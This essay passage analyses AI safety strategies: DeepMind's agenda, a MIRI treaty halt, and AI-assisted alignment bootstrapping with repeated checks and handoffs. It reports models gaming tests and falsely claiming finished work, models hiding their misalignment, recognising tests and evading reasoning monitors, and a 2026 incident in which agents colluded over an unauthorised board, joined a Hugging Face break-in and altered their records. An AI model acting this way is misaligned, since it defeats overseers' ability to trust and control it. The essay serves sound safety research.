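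Only the sixth condition depends purely on what Google chooses to do. Google can choose how hard to work on several of the others, but not whether it succeeds. Shah and colleagues write that if AI turns out to speed up capabilities research much more than safety research, safety may need greater investment. They leave how to do this to future work and don't specify what share of computing power safety should get. By the rule above, this condition belongs in e and most of the others belong in r. A critic who puts all eight into r will call the plan unreliable, and a defender who assumes that Google will spend enough will call it promising, but neither will have said how likely Google is to spend enough.

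### A plan or a research agenda

Shah and colleagues call their paper a research agenda, and a roadmap rather than a solution. In an online exchange about it, a critic asked for a sketch of the whole route to safe superintelligence and thought that DeepMind was proposing to work things out along the way. Rohin Shah, the first author, answered that he would expect such a sketch for projects of up to about ten person-years of research, but not for large, complex ones. The critic offered to bet at ten to one that projects like Apollo and the Manhattan Project had early roadmaps, meaning a list of core technical problems with plausible solutions to try. Shah replied that the paper is a roadmap by that standard, but that people in AI safety usually mean something quite different by "plan". He also complained that hardly anyone outside DeepMind seemed to care whether the paper was consistent or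 likely to work. The critic, who was relying on an AI-written summary of the paper, was not reassured, and said that if DeepMind had no plan for misaligned superintelligence, it should say so loudly, in public and to its own leaders.

Shah has a point about research, because nobody can list in advance the experiments that will solve an unsolved problem, and a detailed list would mostly be wrong. But a company can promise how it will behave without knowing what its researchers will discover. It could set a minimum share of computing power for alignment, or name the test results that would make it stop training. Without such promises, an outsider in 2028 cannot tell whether Google carried out its 2025 approach, because almost anything that includes safety research would count.

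In *On Google's Safety Plan*, Mowshowitz makes a similar demand about the assumption that AI will not improve in sudden jumps. He thinks it is fine to plan mostly for gradual progress. But if an experiment did produce a huge jump, he thinks DeepMind's current plan is to press a big red alarm button, and he wants the company to decide beforehand who may press it and what happens next. Because people will be under great pressure not to press it, he thinks the company has to make strong commitments in advance. Another reader, who liked the paper, thought a shortage of good plans holds back safety at DeepMind less than leaders' reluctance to make even moderate sacrifices.

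### How much of a lead a company would give up

To carry out a plan, a company mainly has to give up time. A company that is ahead of its rivals can slow down for safety until they catch up. After that, it has to accept falling behind or persuade them to slow down too. Kokotajlo once asked an audience of about 100 people, some 40% of them from frontier AI companies, how far ahead the first company to fully automate its AI research would be, and how much of that lead it would give up to develop more safely. According to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?*, a Hungarian news article, the typical answer was that the company would be about three months ahead and would give up a third of that lead.

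That is one month, but Kokotajlo himself says in the interview with Rodriguez and Cox that solving alignment will probably take more than a year, because developers may have to stop and restart training several times and some failures may stay hidden until it is too late. A company that behaved as this audience expected would carry out careful bootstrapping if it required only a month's delay, but not if it required more than a year.

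The show of hands is very weak evidence. Most of the audience did not work at frontier companies, and those who did were guessing what some company's leaders would do, not reporting a decision. People who come to hear Kokotajlo may worry about AI more than their colleagues do. They could also see one another's hands, and nobody seems to have published the full spread of answers. The result reached print when a journalist retold an anecdote from a podcast. We can reasonably conclude that quite a few people close to the industry expect a sacrifice of weeks rather than years, but we can't reasonably put a number on e.

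Companies' past actions are better evidence, though there isn't much of it. OpenAI reportedly never came close to giving its alignment team the computing power it had promised, but it paused one kind of training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. That break-in was serious and had an outside victim. A company that found a worrying test result in private, with rivals three months behind, would find it harder to justify even a two-week delay to its investors.

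## How reliable a long halt with theoretical research would be

In the invented example, a long halt had a 90% chance of working if governments carried it out. To work, the halt has to remove the immediate danger and last long enough, researchers have to solve alignment in the meantime, and developers have to use their findings. If these four conditions were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 97% for the total to reach 90%.

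The fullest case for the plan is in two reports by MIRI's governance team. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare four ways the world might handle advanced AI: a coordinated halt, a US government race to superintelligence, light regulation much like today's, and a standoff in which countries slow each other down by threatening sabotage. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as low for the halt, medium for the standoff and high for the other two. But they list "not a complete strategy" among the halt's drawbacks. Six months later, Scher and colleagues published a draft treaty that explains in detail how to enforce a halt but has much less on what researchers should do during it.

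### What the halt would stop

The draft treaty bans new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and caps further training of existing models at 10²³. American and Chinese inspectors must approve each run between 10²² and 10²⁴, and these runs may use only techniques on an approved list. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be kept in a monitored building. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a small hidden cluster isn't much use for breaking the ban.

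That holds only if algorithms do not improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, 16 chips could do in three days what now takes them two years. The draft restricts research to prevent this.

These rules are a serious proposal for stopping anyone from building superintelligence, but they would work less well the later the halt starts. Scher and colleagues wanted it to start before anyone had trained an AI that could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research just by being run. After that, inspectors would have to control what people do with existing models, which is much harder than checking that nobody trains new ones. In August 2025, existing models did not seem clearly capable enough to require this. A year later, Claude was leading about a quarter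 of Anthropic's research and development, so a halt that began now might need those controls from the start.

A halt could also lead to permanent tyranny. The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that enforcing a global ban would require a global government and greatly increase this risk. Scher and colleagues answer that the current path is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of an aligned superintelligence. Barnett and Scher still rate the risk of a lasting bad regime under a halt as medium. Avoiding misaligned AI but ending up under such a regime would not be a good outcome, so this risk also lowers r.

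### How long it would have to last

Barnett and Scher want the halt to last as long as necessary, even decades or centuries. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but they want governments to prepare for a much longer one because nobody knows how hard alignment is.

An open-ended halt makes r hard to interpret. The plan to "halt until the theory is ready", like "build only safe AI", counts success as part of carrying it out, so r looks excellent almost by definition. Fixing the length of the halt avoids this. Suppose that governments keep up a halt for 30 years and that researchers have the same chance of finishing the theory each year until they succeed. The chance that they finish in time is 78% if the theory takes 20 years on average and 45% if it takes 50, but nobody has good evidence for either average.

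If a halt has no fixed length, the research has to succeed before the halt collapses. Suppose each has a constant chance of happening in any year. Then the probability that the research succeeds first is h / (h + t), where h is how long the halt would last on average and t is how long the research would take on average. To reach 90%, the halt must last nine times as long on average as the research takes, or 180 years for a 20-year problem. Real research probably needs some groundwork before it can succeed at all, which would make short halts even less reliable than this formula suggests.

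A halt may become less stable the longer it lasts. In Gan's worked example, cooperation lasts longer if each rival can verify that the other is matching its safety research, but still only 25.5 months. The example assumes that computing power doubles every six months during the pause, and MIRI's treaty could slow that growth. Even so, a halt of several decades would have to last many times longer than the cooperation in Gan's example.

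A permanent halt would prevent extinction from superintelligence even if the theoretical research failed, so someone who counts survival as a good outcome can give a very durable halt a high r. However, MIRI's governance team presents the halt as a way to build superintelligence safely later.

### Whether research can succeed without stronger models

Barnett and Scher write that the field lacks even a theoretical roadmap for solving the known safety problems with confidence, and that other problems may exist that nobody has noticed. This is a good reason to want more time, but not evidence that more time would be enough.

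Belrose thinks a halt would make alignment research worse. She argues that people get complicated things right by building them, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it, and a halt would keep researchers from seeing what goes wrong in stronger models. She says this happened before OpenAI launched the language model GPT-3 in 2020, when researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they wrote theory, argued about philosophy online and ran toy experiments. She says that MIRI has since admitted that its efforts in this period failed, and that people now widely regard the computer scientist Stuart Russell's "assistance games", another theoretical programme of the time, as mostly irrelevant to modern AI. The progress she credits, including training on human feedback and having models criticise each other's work, came once there were capable models. She expects a halt to bring another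 "winter" in which plausible but false ideas become orthodoxy because no experiment can refute them.

Readers of her post replied that the failure of one approach doesn't show that its rival works. Training on human feedback may only teach a model to play a nicer character, without changing what it would pursue given the chance. If alignment is as hard as MIRI believes, early theorists would probably have failed even if theory was the right approach.

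The history is also a poor guide to a halt that starts now. Theorists in the 2010s had no capable models to study, while researchers during a halt would have all the existing ones. The models of late 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4, the strongest model Belrose assumed researchers would have. They are also still poorly understood, and researchers could spend decades studying how they work. The draft treaty would also let its technical body exempt work such as safety evaluations from the training limits.

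Belrose's claim that alignment and capabilities research are almost inseparable is harder to answer. Training on human feedback made models better behaved and much more useful. A similar discovery during a halt might count as an improvement in training methods, which the draft treaty restricts. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), also from MIRI's governance team, examines how inspectors could enforce such restrictions but leaves open which research to restrict. A broad ban would stop some alignment research, while a narrow one would let AI capabilities gradually increase during the halt.

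MIRI warns that the hardest alignment problems will appear only when mistakes are irreversible. This is an argument against racing ahead, but it also applies to a theory that researchers have tested only on the models of 2026. Thirty years of study would teach them a great deal about those models, yet they would still have to align superintelligence correctly the first time, using a theory untested at that level.

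In Gan's model, each year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later level of ability to 36% of what it would have been. Five years of such research would cut it to about 0.6%, so even a short halt would be extremely valuable. But this result assumes that what people learn from weak systems protects them from strong ones, and MIRI's warning about problems that appear late casts doubt on that. The model's main calibration also assumes that people learn equally fast however capable the systems are, which Belrose would reject.

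### AI-written proofs

AI systems proved several famous mathematical conjectures in 2026, some of them open for decades. This makes theoretical research more promising than it was in the 2010s. A proof checker, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof, lets people rely on a proof without trusting the AI that wrote it. If alignment theory depends on difficult mathematics, a small group of theorists could now do much more of it.

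However, mathematicians had already stated those conjectures precisely, and in alignment much of the work is finding out what to prove. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) suggests that governments could list problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, and relax a halt once researchers had solved them. One candidate comes from the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who propose extracting the algorithm that a neural network has learned and proving that it meets a safety requirement. AI could probably help a lot with the proof, but researchers would still need to extract the algorithm from a network with perhaps a trillion parameters and define "harmful" precisely enough to prove anything about it. A proof checker would not detect a mistake in that definition.

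A halt might not let them use these models. The draft treaty allows existing AI systems to keep running on monitored chips and encourages AI research for specific applications such as scientific discovery, so it would probably allow a system that only did mathematics. But a general model that can prove hard theorems can probably do AI research too, and Scher and colleagues want controls on the use of any AI that could automate much of AI development. Inspectors would then have to distinguish requests for theorems about alignment from requests for theorems that make training cheaper. A treaty strict enough to avoid that problem might also stop researchers from using the models that had made theory look more promising.

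### Making people smarter

Another way to use the time is to improve the researchers. Barnett and Scher list human intelligence enhancement, whole brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer) and safer kinds of AI as things humanity might pursue during a halt. If alignment is too hard for today's scientists, smarter people might solve it without anyone having to trust an AI.

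But enhancing human intelligence would help most in a halt that lasts several decades, which is also the kind most likely to break down early. Some parents already use embryo selection, choosing embryos partly by genetic scores, but the effect on intelligence is mild so far. Even if a much stronger method existed tomorrow, the children would need some 25 years to become researchers, and more time to do the research. Enhancing adults would be much faster, but nobody has a method that would make a large difference. Smarter people might also find better ways to build AI, and some of them might not want to wait.

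Brain emulation may conflict with the treaty. It would probably require a detailed map of the brain's wiring, and Scher and colleagues list connectomics, the study of that wiring, among the fields a treaty might eventually restrict, in case it leads to superintelligence by another route. Anyone counting emulation as a use of the halt would first need to reconcile the two reports on this point.

### Ending the halt

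Even a finished theory helps only if the halt ends for the right reason and developers then follow the theory. Finke looked at major arms-control and environmental treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, and found none with specific criteria for ending the treaty altogether, so governments would have little to copy when writing criteria for ending a halt.

Each way of ending a halt has problems. A fixed date is easy to verify, but it might arrive before the theory is ready, and developers could spend the last few years getting ready to race. A council of experts could judge the actual danger, but governments might weigh the risks differently and ignore it. Companies would try to satisfy any condition as cheaply as possible, while others might try to prolong the halt after it had served its purpose. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which an organisation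 set up at the start would specify the conditions for safe development. Postponing the hardest decision until people know more is sensible, but it means nobody can judge those conditions today.

Scher and colleagues would also require strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to build the more advanced AI cautiously. The United States and China would both have to agree to any change in the treaty, so neither could legally relax it alone, but either could keep it in force for reasons unrelated to safety. Countries would have to keep cooperating after the halt, because a theory that makes development slow or expensive would not protect anyone if a developer ignored it.

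Another problem with a long halt is *compute overhang*, the computing power that builds up during a pause and makes progress faster once the pause ends. Belrose calculates that if the price-performance of AI chips keeps doubling every two and a half years, as it did from 2006 to 2021, the same money will buy 16 times as much computing power after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. If the halt ended all at once, developers could use all of that computing power for training. AI might then improve too fast for anyone to find and fix the faults in one generation before the next arrived.

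Gan's model can be used to estimate the size of the effect. Without a pause, AI takes 18 months to get from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Research capacity grows with the square root of computing power, which doubles every six months. If a five-year pause comes at the start of those 18 months and chips keep accumulating at the usual rate, computing power grows about 1,000-fold and research capacity 32-fold. The same equations then give a transition of about one month. If computing power only quadruples during the pause and then returns to its usual growth, the transition takes about 11 months. The inputs are illustrative, but a halt that limits training without limiting chips could be followed by a very rapid takeoff.

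Belrose assumed that governments would not pause hardware research. MIRI's draft restricts it by banning the design of better AI chips and the development of better ways to make them. The draft also allows the United States and China to limit how many chips factories produce each year, but production continues by default, so an overhang of ordinary chips could still build up. Raising the training limit in small steps, as Finke envisages, would spread out the overhang's effect. Belrose doubts that politicians would stick to a careful schedule, and says that even if they did, the hardware available for training would improve faster than without a pause.

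If the halt collapsed, there would be no schedule. Under the draft treaty, a country that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters. These terms might work against a small country, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China complying after deciding to leave. An overhang is most dangerous in this case, because the theory may be only half finished when the race resumes.

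MIRI's governance team argues in detail that a halt would remove the immediate danger, at least if it started early enough. The team mostly assumes that the halt would last long enough and that the research would succeed, and it only sketches a plan for using the results. If the halt has a 95% chance of removing the danger and the other three steps have an 80% chance each, r is 49%, not 90%. That is still far better than a fallback of 5%, so a pessimist such as MIRI can favour a halt without thinking it very reliable. For someone who puts the fallback at 60%, the same halt would make a good outcome less likely.

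## How reliable it would be to let AI help solve alignment

The 60% is an assumed chance that bootstrapping works, and nothing so far supports that number. Suppose a developer makes a serious attempt, holding back each model until the alignment work on it is ready and giving that work plenty of staff and computing power. Whether any company would do this is a matter of execution probability. If one did, why should we expect it to succeed?

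### The cycle

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), describes the cycle clearly. Developers start with Agent 0, a model that they believe is not *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Many copies of it work with human researchers on ways to align a somewhat stronger model, Agent 1. The team then estimates the chance that Agent 1 is not scheming. If that chance seems high enough, developers deploy Agent 1, which joins the team working on Agent 2. People do a smaller share of the research each time. Developers hope that if each agent is only slightly stronger than the last, the existing team can work out how to align it.

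In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) explains why using AI to help solve alignment might be easier than aligning superintelligence directly. He uses Leike's term "alignment MVP" (short for "minimum viable product") for an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could build an aligned superintelligence unaided, they could also build an alignment MVP, and would then have much faster help. But people might be able to build an alignment MVP even if they could never align superintelligence alone.

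Carlsmith also expects that any AI able to take control from people could do alignment research at the level of top experts. So somebody would probably have an AI good enough to help before a takeover. The difficulty is getting honest work out of it in time. Even then, Carlsmith allows that the problem may be too hard for any amount of expert-level research to solve.

### Five handoffs

A *handoff* is the point at which people rely on AI systems for work they can no longer check. An alignment MVP doesn't require one, since people might still supervise its research. But as the agents get stronger, people will probably have to make several handoffs, each to a new generation. If there are five independent handoffs, each with a 95% chance of going well, the chance that all five go well is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. At 90% each, that chance is close to the 60% in the invented example. For it to reach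 90%, each handoff would need about a 98% chance of going well.

Taking smaller steps doesn't automatically make the process more reliable, because it requires more handoffs. If each handoff has a 95% chance of success, ten handoffs have only about a 60% chance of all succeeding. Ten small handoffs would each need a failure risk of about 2.5% to be as reliable overall as five larger ones at 5%.

The calculation may overestimate how reliable bootstrapping is. The 95% has to be the chance that a handoff goes well given that all the earlier ones did, but developers will know only that the earlier ones seemed to go well. If Agent 2 has a flaw that no test revealed and it helps write the tests for Agent 3, those tests may miss the same flaw. Having seen no problems, developers would still estimate a 95% chance that the next handoff goes well, when the true chance might be much lower.

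The 77% estimate may also be too low, because it treats every failure as final. Developers who notice a flaw can retrain the model, and developers who know that they can't align the next model can stop. The handoffs may also succeed or fail together. If a common cause, such as how hard alignment is, determined the outcome of all five, the chance that all of them succeed would be 95% rather than 77%.

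### Catching failures and trying again

Anthropic's April 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* argues for relying on repair. The title refers to the bumpers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutters. Developers train a model to be helpful and honest, then audit it in many ways at once, for example by examining its internal workings and trying to provoke it into misbehaving. If they find a warning sign, they look for the cause, rewind the training as far as necessary and try again. They keep monitoring the model after release. Anthropic had already done this on a small scale with Claude 3.7. Tests of partly trained versions found signs of cheating on coding tasks, and changes to the training partly fixed the problem.

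The essay hypothesizes that the warning signs will probably stop after fairly few rounds, and that a model that gets this far is very likely to be aligned. This doesn't require anyone to understand alignment deeply. Anthropic thinks such understanding is unlikely to arrive in time and expects developers to "muddle through".

To estimate how much repair could help, let m be the chance that one attempt at training produces a misaligned model, and c the chance that the checks catch such a model. Suppose that aligned models always pass and that developers start over whenever a model fails. The share of passing models that are misaligned is then m(1 − c) / (1 − mc). The table gives the chance that five handoffs in a row go well, for invented values of m and c.

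| Chance that an attempt is misaligned (m) | No checks | Checks catch 80% | Checks catch 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 78% | 94% |
| 50% | 3% | 40% | 78% |
| 90% | almost 0% | 0.6% | 16% |

In the top row, good checks turn a plan that would usually fail into one that nearly always works. The same checks are not enough in the bottom row, because when nine attempts in ten go wrong, checks that catch 80% of misaligned models still let through more misaligned models than aligned ones. Anthropic acknowledges that the danger from a model slipping through depends on how likely misalignment was to begin with. So MIRI and Anthropic could agree on how good the checks are and still disagree about whether to trust a model that passes them.

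The checks may also get worse with use, because each round selects slightly for models that can evade them. Anthropic thinks that developers with a full set of excellent checks might repeat the loop thousands of times without much harm, while those with only two or three might fail after a few rounds. The checks also need different weaknesses. Six checks that each catch half of all misaligned models would together catch 98% if they were independent, but only half if they all missed the same ones.

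This approach could miss the hidden failures that worry Kokotajlo. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, he explains that a clever model that realised it was misaligned might hide this until it no longer needed to. In that case c would be lowest for the most dangerous failures, and a long record of catching other failures would not show this.

Anthropic's essay anticipates this. A model of roughly human ability would have to keep its harmful intentions out of its written reasoning and its internal workings, while telling real opportunities to act on them apart from many artificial ones. Anthropic thinks half a dozen good checks would stop any such model, but it claims this only for models near the level of human experts. It expects current alignment methods to start failing for more capable models, and expects those models to find ways around the checks that no human tester thought of.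 The essay therefore gives reason for optimism about the first handoff or two. For later ones, Anthropic is counting on what its AI researchers will have discovered by then.

### Which research people can check

How much those AI researchers can contribute depends on whether people can tell if their work is good. Carlsmith divides research into three kinds by how people judge it, and alignment includes all three. In "number go up" research, they look at a score, such as how often people can get a model to break its rules. In normal science, they ask whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. This is harder, but scientists have a good record of eventually agreeing. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, experiments and proofs can't settle much, so people have to rely on reasoning. Philosophers have a much weaker record of reaching agreement.

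People can also judge a piece of work by who produced it. A manager's checks may catch an employee's honest mistakes but miss bugs the employee has deliberately hidden, so those checks are enough if the manager has good reason to think the employee is honest. Similarly, developers could check an AI's research less strictly if they could show that the AI wasn't scheming. Carlsmith therefore suggests automating the experimental work first, and using a great deal of it to improve methods of supervising AI and detecting scheming. Those methods would make it safer to automate the conceptual work.

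Bowkis and colleagues argue that letting AI help solve alignment could fail even if no AI schemes. Somebody has to decide what all the experiments imply about the next model, and people are systematically bad at such judgments. Suppose AI researchers write ten papers, each giving evidence that the next model is safe. If all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and the theory is wrong, all ten may be wrong. Anyone who treated them as independent evidence when assessing the model's safety would be far too confident.

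Using AIs as researchers may make this worse. Copies of a model share the same training, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Training on human feedback can reward well-hidden errors, as OpenAI pointed out in 2022. Current models also oversell their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing 29% of the time. Reviewers can still easily catch many of these errors, but that may change as the tasks get harder to check.

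Human scientists make mistakes too, and whole fields have believed false theories for decades. Physicists accepted that light travelled through an invisible "aether" until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon it. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct their mistakes, because they could discover that a safety assessment was overconfident only after a misaligned AI has been released.

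Carlsmith's plan could still work, but it needs experiments whose weaknesses differ. A thousand results from copies of one model using one method might add less to a safety assessment than a few from people who started with different assumptions.

### What AI researchers have done so far

In 2025, AI systems mostly helped with parts of alignment research. For example, Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic released that October, uses one model to create situations that might lead another to misbehave. In 2026, Anthropic published two experiments in which AI agents proposed ideas, tested them and built on the results by themselves.

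The first, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April), studies how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments, a small-scale version of people supervising superintelligence. A method scores 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have by learning from the correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel and sharing their findings, reached 0.97 in five days. That took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000.

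The result is impressive, but the methods transferred unevenly. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, while another worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it made no measurable difference. They suspect they applied it badly. The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted, such as working out some of the hidden test answers from the scores they received. When the researchers fixed these loopholes, the agents found new ones.

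*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published by Chen, Wen and Kirchner in August, covers ten known problems, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. For each problem, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for training methods to reduce it in a small open model. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents never saw the test questions, and one further test was entirely hidden from them. For each problem, the model trained with the top method beat the untrained model on that hidden test. The methods chosen for further testing kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times as large.

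The experiment also compared the agents with 28 people who had published research on these problems. On all seven problems that people worked on, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. The comparison favored the agents, because the people had up to eight hours to propose an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' best method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the agents cost about $4 an hour and the people $150, so even if the people would have won with equal time, a developer could run many agents for the same money.

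The same paper includes the closest thing so far to one round of bootstrapping. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. It needed only about 2,400 training examples.

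This is good evidence that AI can fix alignment failures that people already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues say their results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise, and they didn't test whether the improvements would survive further training on other tasks. They also relied on Claude at almost every stage. Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and confirmed cases of cheating, while another Claude model ran and judged the main behavioural audits. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%), usually an agent rerunning the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but that count wouldn't include cheating that Claude can't recognise.

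### Whether the researchers can be trusted

The small amount of cheating in those experiments did little damage because the researchers were looking for it. The Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 was far more serious. Two staff members of the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating it, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings.

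According to Greenblatt's summary, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on a cybersecurity test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, most commonly to learn how the test's scoring worked so that they could trick it. To get information for the others, some deliberately ended their own attempts at the test. Agents also tried to make their cheating look legitimate and alter records of what they had done. But the investigators rarely found agents that seemed to want to deceive people. Nearly all the investigators' evidence came from one week, and they did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

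These agents were not plotting to take over the world, but their motive matters less for alignment research than it might seem, because an agent that fakes a result to get a good score produces the same false result as a saboteur. Their cooperation is also a problem for any plan in which copies of a model check one another. Anthropic has found that teams of agents can produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. However, the investigators could learn the agents' motives by reading their reasoning, the kind of evidence *Putting up Bumpers* relies on.

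OpenAI appeared to fix the problem quickly. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September model, OpenAI reports that the rate of going beyond authorised limits in a test fell from 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the break-in, to 0% for GPT-6 Astra. Developers may have caught and repaired the failure, or the new model may have learned to behave well when it notices a test. Transformer reports that Apollo Research, which tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, found that it often recognised tests. Apollo concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI wrote that if the model secretly underperformed on purpose, "we would likely be unable to catch it". It later added to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

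The next model made this harder. In November, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing it was being tested, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The two models scored about the same on most alignment tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests are becoming more misleading and the challenge is growing.

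A model can recognise a test without misbehaving, and it may act just as well outside the test. But its pass is then weaker evidence of good behaviour, and the same ability could weaken several checks at once. In the middle row of the table, lowering c from 95% to 80% cuts the chance of five good handoffs from 78% to 40%. Nobody has measured c for a real model, so these numbers only illustrate how much that chance could depend on it.

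GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, so models are becoming more useful for research while tests of their alignment become less informative. In passages of the system card that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model could alter test results or mislead researchers in ways that look like ordinary work, and that this could compromise the safety measures for later models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment while training and testing models, so it relies heavily on isolating them. But neither isolation nor monitoring can make a model do its research honestly.

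### How much time the cycle needs

Repair takes time, and a developer that runs out of time loses much of the benefit of repair. In the middle row of the table, with checks that catch 95% of misaligned models, nearly half of all attempts fail the checks, so five handoffs take an average of 9.5 attempts. If each attempt takes a month, a developer with a year has an 85% chance of getting five models through the checks, while one with five months has a 4% chance. If a developer kept to the five-month schedule by releasing every first attempt, the chance that all five models were aligned would be 3%, the same as with no checks.

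Testing an alignment solution may take less than a month. Chen and colleagues' agents tested more than 50 solutions on a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in 60 hours. But Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only when models work for days at a time, and researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where it is easier to tell whether a change worked.

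Kokotajlo expects the work to take more than a year, and in the interview with Rodriguez and Cox he doubts that people could finish it in a decade by themselves. He finds it plausible that a billion aligned, human-level AI researchers thinking 100 times as fast as people could do it in a few years. On this view, extra time is much more useful after a successful first handoff. Before the handoff, most of it would have to go into making sure that the AI researchers were aligned.

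Both of the more hopeful essays accept that developers may still need more time even with bootstrapping. Carlsmith thinks restraint remains extremely important even with good AI researchers, and Anthropic writes that if alignment proves slow and expensive, its plan works only if competition and regulation allow developers to take as long as they need. By November 2026, OpenAI had held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

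How developers use the extra time also matters, whether it comes from a treaty or from one company's lead. If a model recognises the tests, running them for another year would produce more passes but little more reason to trust it. Using that year to develop a check with a different weakness could make every later handoff more reliable.

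## How likely governments are to agree to a halt or slowdown

Governments could give every developer more time at once, by law or by treaty. Forecasters can estimate how likely this is by counting how often governments have made similar agreements, or by dividing the event into steps and estimating the probability of each.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that an AI accident or a frightening new ability alarms both the US and Chinese governments within five years. Suppose also that they have a 30% chance of agreeing to a halt if that happens and a 5% chance if it doesn't. The chance of an agreement is then 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 20%. Crises account for 18 of those 20 percentage points, so the estimate depends mostly on how governments behave when they are frightened. These numbers are invented, and better estimates would have to start with historical evidence.

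### What earlier agreements show

| Precedent | Time to reach it | How long it held | What people gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| START and New START | Nine years for START, one for New START | 1994 to 2009 and 2011 to 2026 | Nuclear weapons above a ceiling |
| Iran nuclear deal | About two years of serious talks | About 28 months until the US left | Most of Iran's enriched uranium, in return for relief from sanctions |
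| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Seven years from a UN resolution calling for one | Since 1970 | The right to nuclear weapons, for all but five members |
| Covid lockdowns | Weeks | Months to about two years | Much of ordinary life |

The START treaties are the best evidence that bitter rivals can inspect each other for a long time. American and Russian inspectors visited each other's missile bases, and New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. *Introducing Plan A* notes that New START broke down in 2023 over Ukraine and expired in 2026. Its breakdown over a dispute that wasn't about warheads is a precedent for Kokotajlo's worry about Taiwan.

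An agreement that rests on one president's signature may not last after that president leaves office. The Iran nuclear deal ended because the United States elected a new president, who withdrew from it in 2018 while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran later enriched uranium to a higher level than it had before the deal.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the most encouraging case. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, and today there are nine. Most governments have gone without nuclear weapons for more than half a century. But the treaty let the five countries that already had the bomb keep it. It is therefore a poor precedent for getting the United States and China to agree to a halt, though a good one for getting countries like Brazil or France to join once those two have agreed.

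How long an AI agreement can be expected to last depends heavily on which past agreement is used as the precedent. Suppose an AI agreement has the same chance of collapsing in each year it is in force. If such agreements last 30 years on average, roughly as long as the two START treaties lasted together, one has an 85% chance of surviving five years and a 37% chance of surviving thirty. If they last 28 months on average, as the Iran deal did, the chance is 12% for five years and practically nil for thirty. Two cases are too few to show which average is right, so the estimate has to be a wide range.

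Past agreements deserve more weight as evidence when they were hard to reach for the same reasons an AI halt would be. It matters whether the parties gave up something they already had or only something they might have built, whether each could check on the other, and whether a cheater would have gained a decisive advantage. START comes closest to an AI halt on all of these. It took nine years to negotiate, and by then the United States and the Soviet Union had possessed nuclear weapons for decades.

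### Where AI differs from nuclear weapons

Inspectors can count missiles, but Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that AI offers nothing similar to count, because the same model can write a legal brief and help with a phishing campaign. (According to their own note, Claude wrote most of the section containing this argument.) This is a good argument against a treaty that bans harmful uses of AI, but a weaker one against a halt, because inspectors would mainly look for large training runs, which need many chips and a lot of electricity. *Introducing Plan A* notes that only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them.

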